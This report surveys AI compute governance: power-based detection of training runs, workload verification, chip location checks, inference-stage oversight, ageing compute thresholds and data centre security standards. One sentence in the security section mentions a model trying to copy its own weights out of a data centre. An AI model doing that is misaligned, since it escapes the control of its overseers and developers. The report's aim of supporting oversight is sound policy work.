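Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s and says the chips will serve a chatbot. The provider would expect the load to rise during working hours and fall at night. If the chips instead ran at a steady load for six weeks and exchanged data almost only with one another, the provider would ask the customer why. The customer may have an innocent explanation, such as a large batch of documents to process, and can show evidence for it.

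The customer's declaration makes the task much easier, because the provider only has to judge whether the computation fits the description, rather than recognise every possible kind of computation. The declaration also gives an authority a specific statement to hold the customer to.

Training has become less distinctive since Heim and colleagues wrote. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model produce many answers, scores them, and uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. Much of this computing is inference, although its purpose is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to separate as their patterns of computation converge.

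### How far the early evidence goes

The most often quoted accuracy for workload classification is 95%. It comes from work on the MIT Supercloud data set, which contains machine-level records of more than 3,000 tasks run on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these data reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures (basic model designs). Ansari describes the same result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training.

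Heim and colleagues' wording suggests that the figure measures success at recognising which design of model is running, which is a different task from recognising that someone is training a model. If so, the figure is weak evidence of whether a provider could tell a training run from a busy chatbot. It does show that machine-level records contain a lot of information about the work being done.

Heim and colleagues give reasons for doubting that the result would carry over to commercial clusters. Researchers in this field mostly ran the sample tasks themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than those of real customers would be. They used few hardware configurations and cluster sizes. A customer that deliberately disguises its work will also be harder to classify.

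Even if the 95% did carry over, it could be too low. Take 1,000 large rentals, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and a test that is right 95% of the time for both kinds:

| | Test raises an alarm | Test raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Anything else | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, about 16%, would be correct. If every alarm led to a report to a regulator, about five out of six reports would concern a customer that had done nothing of interest. The test is still useful because it reduces 1,000 cases to 59 and misses very few of the cases it is meant to find.

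Checking billing records before running a classifier makes a large difference. The records can rule out most rentals, because the customer had too few chips for too short a time. If this left 50 candidates, including all 10 training runs, the same test would raise 9.5 correct alarms and 2 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be right. A provider that uses the classifier only to decide which customers to question can tolerate many more errors than one that cuts customers off automatically.

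### Tests with power measurements

Ansari's April 2026 study found no published figures for how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several experiments that directly test whether training can be distinguished from inference have since begun to supply them.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight language models or did one of 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. It identified training mainly by a brief dip in power when the program updates the model's parameters. Rahman and Tajdari had earlier reached 98% accuracy across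 nine types of chip, using readings from the chips' own sensors.

These figures are more useful for this purpose than the MIT result, but the experiment used one chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters. Its training recordings covered ordinary fine-tuning on example data but not reinforcement learning. A frontier run also spreads one model over tens of thousands of chips, each of which does only part of the work.

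*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on a data centre's power supply could reveal, since putting a sensor on every chip would be impractical in a building with 200,000 of them. In most large training runs, all the chips calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. That rate drifts because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, so the researchers adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow a tone whose pitch drifts.

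The method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. A meter that took two readings a second was enough. Among the 1,000 rentals, those rates would produce 9.6 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones, so about half the alarms would be right. A meter running all day would produce 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% error rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. The researchers therefore combine the recordings, which lets them use a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run over a whole day. At that rate, the other 990 rentals would produce about one false alarm.

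All of this data was simulated. In the simulation, the main task accounted for nine-tenths of the AI work's peak power, whereas many commercial buildings house several large customers at once. The meter detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also trigger it. The obvious next experiment would be a trial in a working data centre, with the operator's consent and a known schedule of tasks.

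Such measurements can also be used to **check a customer's declaration**. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that an inspector read the customer's code once, confirm that it is the approved task, and record the chip's power draw while the code runs. Later, the inspector would only have to check that the power draw still matches, without further access to the code.

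Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a program that checks a GPU's declared workload against its supply current, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The program learned from recordings of idling and inference, with no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 periods of training inserted among periods of inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

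If each chip in a cluster of 40,000 had its own monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the cluster would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. The 8.8-hour figure rests on a single alarm, which is too few to establish a rate, and a real system would compare neighbouring chips before alerting anyone. Even so, an authority should ask for error rates per cluster rather than per chip.

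The experiment also showed how an honest mistake can disable the check. Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings used to train the program but kept them in the recordings used to set its alarm level. Idling therefore registered as abnormal, which raised the alarm level so far that the monitor missed all 188 spells of training. It also raised no alarms during permitted work, so an inspector would have thought it was working perfectly. Running some known training from time to time would expose the fault, since the working monitor flagged all of it and the broken one flagged 0.17%. Customers who change their software often would also need new recordings each time, and nobody has estimated what this would require.

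An authority can own a meter on the power supply, which matters most where the provider and the developer belong to the same group. Readings from a chip's own sensors pass through software that the company controls. An outside meter works without relying on that software, but somebody has to install, protect and read it. The signal is also sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers recovered the design of a model, and even its weights, from physical emissions. A slow meter on the whole building reveals far less than a fast sensor on a chip, so it is easier to justify to a developer worried about its secrets.

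### Training data, safety tests and confidential computing

Data on power use and network traffic cannot establish whether a developer trained a model on dangerous biological data, ran the safety test it says it ran, or reported the result correctly. Heim and colleagues call this kind of check detailed workload verification. They conclude that providers cannot do it today without seeing the customer's code or data, and they consider such access unacceptable.

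Confidential computing might offer a way round this. Many newer processors, including the H100, have a protected area in which a program runs without the machine's owner being able to read or alter it. In the case of a safety test, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. The developer loads the model and the test into the protected area, and the chip checks that its own basic software is genuine.
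3. The test runs. The chip issues a signed statement that identifies the exact program and model by a digital fingerprint, and gives the result.
4. The provider or the regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. It learns the result but never sees the weights.

The signed statement proves that a particular program ran and what it produced, but not that the test was a good one or that the developer later released the same model. An authority would need the fingerprints of both models to compare the one on sale with the one tested.

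A developer can prove that it used a certain data set in a training run, but proving that it never used a data set is harder. It has to account for all the compute it had, because it could have trained on that data during any hours it left out.

Capacity is the main technical obstacle. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, existing versions for AI chips did not yet support tasks that run on several chips at once. The study bases this on an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues, which also reports Nvidia's suggestion that its next generation would add such support. Until protection extends across a cluster, the technique is better suited to testing a small model than to training a large one. Its security record on ordinary processors is also mixed. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, one of the best-known versions, and designers generally do not try to protect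 against an expert with physical access to the machine.

A different approach lets an inspector check the training itself. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. In a version by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, the chips would record fingerprints of the parameters automatically. The repeated training would run on a cluster that both sides trust, so the data would not have to leave it afterwards. According to Shavit, secure and efficient procedures for this still need to be developed.

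### Ansari's readiness ratings

Chips could also do some of the measuring themselves. Ansari reviewed twenty hardware-related mechanisms, from billing records to remote off-switches, and rated how close each is to use. "Deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "need research" are plausible but have no prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Several mechanisms appear more than once because their variants differ.

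| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Provider records; workload classification with cooperative customers; power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Denial of cloud access; export controls; licensing based on reports |
| Near-term | Classification without cooperation; identity checks; location checks by software; chip registry | Remote checks of a chip's software, using existing commercial features | External limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking supplies |
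| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip | Confidential computing for AI workloads; proof of training; a separate guard processor that certifies what a chip did; remote checks that withstand a hostile state | Off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | None | Training that starts only with several parties' approval | Limits on communication built into chips; political acceptance of remote disabling |

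Almost everything in the top row relies on records, reports or site visits, and a regulator drafting rules in 2026 could require any of it. Most of the mechanisms that would let a developer prove a claim to someone who distrusts it are two rows down.

Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on the literature rather than on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The top rating for workload classification still seems generous, since it rests on the MIT data. On the evidence so far, classification is good enough to help a provider decide which customers to question, but not to serve as proof against them.

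Counting operations on the chip shows why the methods in the lower rows will take time. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers built the counters to find faults and left them open to the software that manages the chip. One proposal for tamper-resistant control would scatter 10,000 security blocks over each chip, using only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The obstacle is time. Aarne and colleagues, whose estimate Ansari uses, expect development to take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would need about four more years to become common. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, an authority could rely on such chips starting between 2032 and 2034.

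### Where the chips are

Location checks are the hardware mechanism closest to wide use. They are meant to catch chips smuggled to countries under US export controls, and they do not show what a chip is doing. They could still help an authority keep a register of large clusters up to date, because it could check that a provider's declared machines are in its declared buildings.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method, which relies on "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's response within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Beijing,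 because that round trip would take at least 29 thousandths of a second. A slow response is much weaker evidence of location, because networks also add delays.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that chips already on the market would need only a firmware update to support location verification, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimated that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions a demonstration on H100s.

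*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It finds the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and says that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends using signal-based checks to produce leads and physical inspections to follow them up. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour.

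The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Companies could meet the requirement through inspections, signals or their own attestations (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could meet those demands. In November the bill was one of three chip security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out that the text rules out any reading that would require kill switches.

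Nvidia has since acted without waiting for legislation, announcing on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool verifies the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, so Ansari's "near-term" rating for location checks by software may be out of date. But Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, and American cloud companies are exempt.

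The arrangement also leaves the chip seller in charge of the tool that checks where the chips went. CSET recommends that an independent body certified by the Commerce Department run the servers instead, to avoid a conflict of interest. This would also make a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times.

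## Covering the running of models and training that falls below the thresholds

An authority that measures a training run learns little about what happens to the model afterwards. Users and other companies can make a finished model much more capable without retraining it. Developers also need less compute each year to match an older model, so capable models gradually fall below any fixed threshold. The companies that run models already have much of the technology needed to oversee their use. This technology works mainly against ordinary customers, and hardly at all against a government that runs models on its own machines.

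### Abilities added after training

Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from the model itself "non-model gains" and describe three kinds.

**Inference gains** come from letting a model use more computation on each task, either to write out a longer chain of reasoning or to make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, and software can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so the gain is usually smaller. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters perform on par with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

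**Systems gains** come from the software around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions, or a program that coordinates several copies of it. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Such software costs little compared with pre-training, and once someone publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

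**Asset gains** come from resources the developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised equipment, so the developer cannot test for them before release. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

The main objection is that the underlying model still limits what can be done with it. Big Sleep and most other impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the best models stay ahead. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, but they want to add to the rules for model developers rather than replace them.

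*Beyond Training*, Ansari's September 2026 study of inference-stage oversight, describes existing compute thresholds as not addressing inference. Inference does not trigger the rules, but some of their requirements apply to it once a model is covered. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold must assess risks from the model's use and report serious incidents. The gap concerns models below the threshold and companies that run a model somebody else developed.

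### How a fixed threshold ages

Take a model that needed exactly 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in August 2025. Assume that the training compute needed to match it falls by a factor of three each year, roughly the rate Ansari uses. Assume also that the developer trains for 90 days on H100s that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. After *t* years, the compute needed is 10^25 ÷ 3^*t*:

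| Date | Training compute needed | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| August 2026 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,070 |
| August 2027 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 |
| August 2028 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 |
| August 2029 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 40 |

Within a year, a developer could build an equally capable model without having to notify the European Commission, although the Commission could still designate it. By about October 2029, training such a model would take less than 10^23 FLOP, so the AI Act would normally not count it as a general-purpose model.

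The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates ranging from about 2.8 to 4 times a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites a range of two to six times a year. A tenfold fall takes 3.3 years at the low end of that range and 1.3 years at the high end. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses falls in cost of 16 to 26 times a year, but thinks such figures overstate progress in algorithms. All these estimates also treat equal benchmark scores as equal capability, which may overstate what small models can do.

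The price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). This figure is better known than those in the table above, but it doesn't belong there because the table covers training. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) derives it from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, with data since 2023. Individual cases vary widely. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in just under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, when the average rate would have produced about a 47-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) puts the general rate lower, at five to ten times a year.

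A limit on inference would need revising even more often than one on training, because the amount of work a dollar buys grows 13-fold a year. If a law covered customers who spent more than $1 million a year on running models, a customer just under the limit could, at that rate of growth, buy 169 times as much work of the same quality two years later.

### Thresholds as a first filter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. The worked example supports her criticism if a threshold is meant to identify every dangerous model.

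*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds on the grounds that compute is an indirect but practical proxy for risk. Frontier training requires compute, an authority can count it, and a developer can estimate it before a run starts, when there is no model to test. The paper proposes using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold, which regulators should be able to change quickly, but not as the main trigger, because they can miss risks that nobody has thought of. Ansari also wants to keep thresholds as a preliminary screen. Erben and colleagues propose a way to measure and update the EU's threshold but leave inference as an open problem. Ansari considers their work the most detailed technical defence of that threshold.

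The defence is convincing for a threshold that decides which developers must come forward first, but it doesn't justify treating a model as safe because it falls below that threshold. Several alternatives would cover more models.

**Moving the threshold** requires deciding what it should track. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the compute used for frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a fixed capability has been falling. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 would be about 2 × 10^26 if it tracked the frontier, but about 10^24, nearly 200 times lower, if it tracked a fixed capability. Since one threshold can't track both, a law could use a high one for the most demanding duties and a low one that required only a short notice and a basic test.

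**Lowering the threshold** covers more models and more harmless work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specify thresholds. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, and the two most permissive would ban it above 10^27, which suggests that there is no settled method for choosing the number. Scher and colleagues' proposal would also regulate training from 10^22 FLOP. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would pass that in 18 days, so the proposal could cover many university research groups.

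**Testing capabilities** addresses the concern more directly. Pacchiardi and colleagues, for example, would classify models under the AI Act by their performance in four cognitive domains. But the results depend on how hard the tester tries. Because the limit of what a model can do is increasingly hard to find, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. An authority also can't test a model it doesn't know about, so capability tests still need a rule that brings models to its attention.

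**Counting inference as well** would reflect how models now gain ability. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that training and inference compute shape a model's capabilities together, and that policy needs a view of both. As an illustration, a rule could add the logarithms of the two amounts of compute, each with its own weight:

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If *a* were twice *b*, a model with a tenth of the training compute would need 100 times the inference compute to reach the same score. The formula captures this trade-off, but the right weights differ between tasks. Before release, the developer knows only the training compute, because users partly decide the inference compute. The formula therefore suits a rule for whoever runs the model better than a rule for whoever trains it.

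### Ansari's twenty inference-stage mechanisms

*Beyond Training* examines what an authority could demand from the companies that run models. Ansari searched the documentation of four services as it stood in May 2026: those of Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, and Amazon's Bedrock. Ansari identifies twenty mechanisms and rates each on the four-point scale used in Ansari's hardware study.

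| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable: a commercial basis is in use | Usage counts per request; counts of reasoning and cached text; records of the region serving a request; account identity and request tracing | Signed records of tool use; reports of capability tests; logs of sources retrieved; visible reasoning | Access control per customer; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; suspension of service |
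| Near-term: 2–3 years | Classifying requests by which parts of the model they activate | Proof that a model ran in protected hardware | None |
| Requires research: 5–10 years | None | Cryptographic proof that a given model produced an output; hardware certificate for each output | None |
| Speculative: no commercial basis | Power and cost monitoring per request | None | None |

Fifteen of the twenty are in the top row. That rating means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator could rely on it as it stands. Reports of capability tests are in the top row, for example, although their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that runs the test. Power monitoring is at the bottom, although Ansari acknowledges that power meters and chip sensors already exist and that providers just don't report the readings for each request. "Near-term"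 would be a better rating for power monitoring under the scale's own definition.

A second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and on the other two the second rater was one step more cautious. The study summarises this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Exact agreement was 71.4%, and the published figures imply that chance alone would have produced 38.8%:

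kappa = (0.714 − 0.388) ÷ (1 − 0.388) ≈ 0.53

The headline figure of 0.74 comes from a version that penalises small disagreements less. By the usual convention, 0.74 is "substantial" agreement and 0.53 is "moderate". With only seven items, changing one rating moves the 0.74 figure by about 0.13. The check suggests that another careful reader would reach similar ratings, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right about whether a mechanism works.

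Ansari then rated the mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, formed by combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, operator, user, and someone who modifies the model. Nobody repeated these 240 ratings. Ansari rated thirteen mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user and three against a highly capable one. None was rated adequate against a highly capable operator, such as a state that hosts its own models. Protected hardware, signed records and rate limits were rated as offering partial protection against such an operator, and the other seventeen mechanisms as inadequate.

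The result for states follows largely from the definition, because a state with its own machines can switch off the filters and falsify the logs, so the finding is believable without a test. The partial rating for rate limits is harder to accept. Ansari reasons that the operator must still go through some provider's platform to reach commercial scale, but a government that wants a model for its own use doesn't have to.

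Someone who modifies a model can remove safeguards that the developer trained into it. Safeguards outside the model, such as a separate filter, a rate limit or the provider's power to suspend an account, still work unless that person also controls the platform. Regulators should therefore not accept a model's own refusals as the only safeguard.

The ratings can help a regulator choose what to require soon and which research to fund. They don't include error rates, costs, or estimates of how often a mechanism would stop real misuse. Measuring that would take trials with the providers' cooperation, including attempts to defeat the mechanisms.

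### Duties for companies that run models

Ansari identifies seven of the twenty mechanisms as the main tools for a national regulator: usage counts, account identity, access control, output filters, limits on location, rate limits and suspension. These could give the regulator information and a way to stop a service. None is a verification mechanism, so a regulator that required all seven would still need inspectors to check that a company's counts and filters were genuine.

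A law would also have to specify what it requires. All four services filter outputs, but Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers, OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers must choose to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. If the law only required companies to "provide" a filter, some customers could leave it unused.

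The company that hosts a model can add its own rules to the developer's. Google's Vertex AI keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, regardless of the developer's retention policy. This shows that a host can carry duties for a model it did not train. A law could apply such duties to any company that serves a model above a certain level of capability, or that serves very large numbers of users. The duties would then still apply to the hosting of an open-weight model trained below the threshold, even if its developer was exempt.

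Goemans and colleagues would also place duties on companies that build especially capable systems on other companies' models, since the builders know best what their software adds to the model. Most applications add nothing dangerous, and it would be hard to find the few that do among thousands of businesses.

Regulators in the United States and the EU run databases of harmful reactions to drugs, which reveal rare dangers that trials missed. Ansari suggests that regulators could likewise monitor AI after release by collecting incident reports themselves instead of leaving this to providers. Citing work by Chatzipanagiotis, Ansari also draws a lesson from aviation, where people report more candidly when their reports don't expose them to liability and when the investigators are independent of both the companies and the regulator.

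### Monitoring what users ask

Metering a training run involves measuring chip-hours for a small number of corporate customers, whereas monitoring requests means examining what people write to a chatbot, including questions about their health, marriages or legal troubles. Ansari compares this to surveillance of communications and considers it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the GDPR would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful.

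The volume of requests makes the problem worse. If a service handled a billion requests a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in 100,000, reviewers would receive 10,000 false alarms every day. At the same error rate, screening 1,000 large compute rentals would almost never produce a false alarm.

Providers already keep some of this material. OpenAI stores logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. A new law might therefore change who can read the logs more than how much companies collect.

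Goemans and colleagues describe a narrower approach that combines several signals. An automated filter would keep a customer's logs only when it found strong signs of a particular misuse, such as developing a pathogen. A person would review the logs only if the customer's inference had also risen sharply and its verified business didn't explain the change. Goemans and colleagues doubt that even this approach would be legally and commercially workable at the necessary scale. The approach also fails for customers who rent bare machines and run their own models, because the provider doesn't see their requests. Usage patterns alone may not help, since heavy inference is becoming common.

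An authority could find out where to look more closely without reading any conversations. It could collect each large customer's total usage, the models a provider hosts, the number of accounts the provider has suspended, and reports of serious incidents. To obtain the text of specific requests, it could use targeted orders with judicial oversight.

### Models and clusters that providers do not control

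Duties on providers cover an open-weight model only while it runs on a provider's machines, not when people run it on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. An authority that found a dangerous ability in a frontier model might then have about a year before people could run a model with that ability at home. It could use that time to strengthen defences elsewhere, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Goemans and colleagues call such measures societal resilience. The United States already plans to require federally funded researchers to use suppliers that screen.

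Training can escape provider-based oversight too. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a determined developer could train large models on hardware spread across many sites that existing and proposed rules would not cover.

Rahman's main remedies are registers of clusters and of individual chips. Past rules and proposals for registering clusters measured only their speed. Rahman starts from Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, which would register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Rahman would also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, because memory limits how large a model a site can hold. Ordinary research workstations and a standard server with eight H100s would stay below both limits.

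A threshold of 16 H100 chips is very low by current standards. The EU's energy database starts at data centres large enough for about 400 H100s, and Biden's order would have covered clusters of about 100,000. An authority would have to find out how many universities and ordinary businesses own more than 16 before it could estimate the cost of a register.

A chip register would record who owns each chip, each transfer, and when the chip goes out of use. Dispersed training is less efficient than training in one place and so needs more chips, so a large number of unaccounted-for chips would be a useful warning. The register would be least complete for chips sold before it began, which can stay in use for years. Rahman doesn't expect registration to make evasion impossible, only more expensive and harder to hide, because evaders would need more sites and more staff. The paper therefore recommends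 rewards and protection for whistleblowers, along with inspections at short notice, since finding one site could lead investigators to the others.

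## Securing data centres, cutting off customers and supervising providers

Registers and meters achieve little if a thief can copy a model's weights or if nobody can stop a customer that breaks the rules. Solving either problem depends on the compute provider. A provider can easily close a customer's account, but it usually can't stop one particular model from running on machines the customer controls. The security standards written for AI data centres since 2025 don't bind private companies, and neither the EU nor the United States has a regulator that checks how well providers monitor their customers.

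### What the provider protects and what the customer protects

Heim and colleagues explain that a typical cloud provider guards the building, updates the hardware's basic software, disposes of old machines safely, keeps customers' work separate and runs the firewalls. The customer decides which of its staff can log in, trains them, and protects the data its programs produce. Large providers offer tools for encryption and access control, often for free, but the customer has to use them properly.

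Some weaknesses lie in layers that only the provider controls, so a developer that rents the machines can't fix them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives several examples. Each server has a small management processor that lets administrators restart and repair it remotely. An attacker who takes over this processor can get beneath the operating system and may keep that access even after a complete reinstallation. If the provider doesn't clear a chip's memory properly between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what the last one left there.

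Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a customer following good practice at a security-conscious provider was probably safe from most opportunistic attackers. They considered the same measures "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers, who have the expertise and money to keep trying. They did not test this, but later work supports it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out what protection against states would require. They hope to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, which implies that developers don't have it yet.

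### Security standards written since 2025

SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level on a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. The draft standard assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion, several years to work, and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Such an attacker could recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, or break into the building.

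The draft's answer is to cut the developer's network off from the outside world and keep the weights in an inner enclave that runs only approved programs. A physical limit on the enclave's connection would slow theft even if every other defence failed. Suppose a model has 10^12 parameters, each stored in 8 bits, and the connection carries one million bits per second:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days

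The same connection could carry 125,000 characters of ordinary text every second, which is plenty for a research team. A public chatbot would need far more, and at a billion bits per second a thief could copy the weights in just over two hours. The limit therefore works best for a model used only inside the company, which fits the draft's main use case of a developer close to automating its own research.

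The design would be expensive and disruptive. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Microsoft is already linking distant data centres with dedicated cables to allow such training, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and they know of no reliable way to detect sabotaged training data. Their barriers would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out, although this version has no measures specifically for that threat.

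General security standards don't fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys the most widely used ones and finds that they were not designed for AI training. Ordinary defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a building, whereas most traffic in a training cluster passes between machines inside it, in volumes that monitoring tools may not be able to handle. The standards also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a developer saves to resume training after a fault. A checkpoint is worth stealing because it is a portable copy of the model. The survey covers only data centres with a single owner and user. Renting adds problems, because the customer, the owner of the model and the operator of the building may all need protection from one another.

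| Rule or standard | Status in late 2026 | What it covers | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025 | The model and its physical infrastructure | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| SL5 standard, version 0.1 | Preliminary draft, March 2026 | Protection against the most capable states | Nobody |
| NIST's data centre analysis | First public draft, July 2026 | The computing environment only | Nobody; voluntary outside government |
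| RAND's SL3 standard | Presented in July 2026 | A less demanding security level | Nobody |
| US framework for whole AI data centres | In preparation | Also buildings, power, staff and suppliers | Nobody yet |

*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the American work follows from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL3 and SL5 standards and the wider framework. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that NIST write a standard with the defence and homeland security departments, and that governments map the Chinese-made components in AI data centres and find other suppliers. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but that doesn't commit either company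 to build anything.

Article 55 is the only binding rule in the table, and it addresses the developer. A developer that rents its machines has to arrange for guards, locks and firmware security by contract, because the provider controls them. A law could place the duty on the provider directly, as American law already does for data centres that hold medical records or arms data. Any such law should allow for construction times. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add the right buildings and chips at short notice, so if a legislature acts only after a major theft, protection may take several more years.

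### Deciding that a customer has broken a rule

A provider can enforce its own terms of service and decide when a customer has broken them. But a regulator or a court should normally decide whether a customer has broken the law, because the provider has a commercial interest in the answer.

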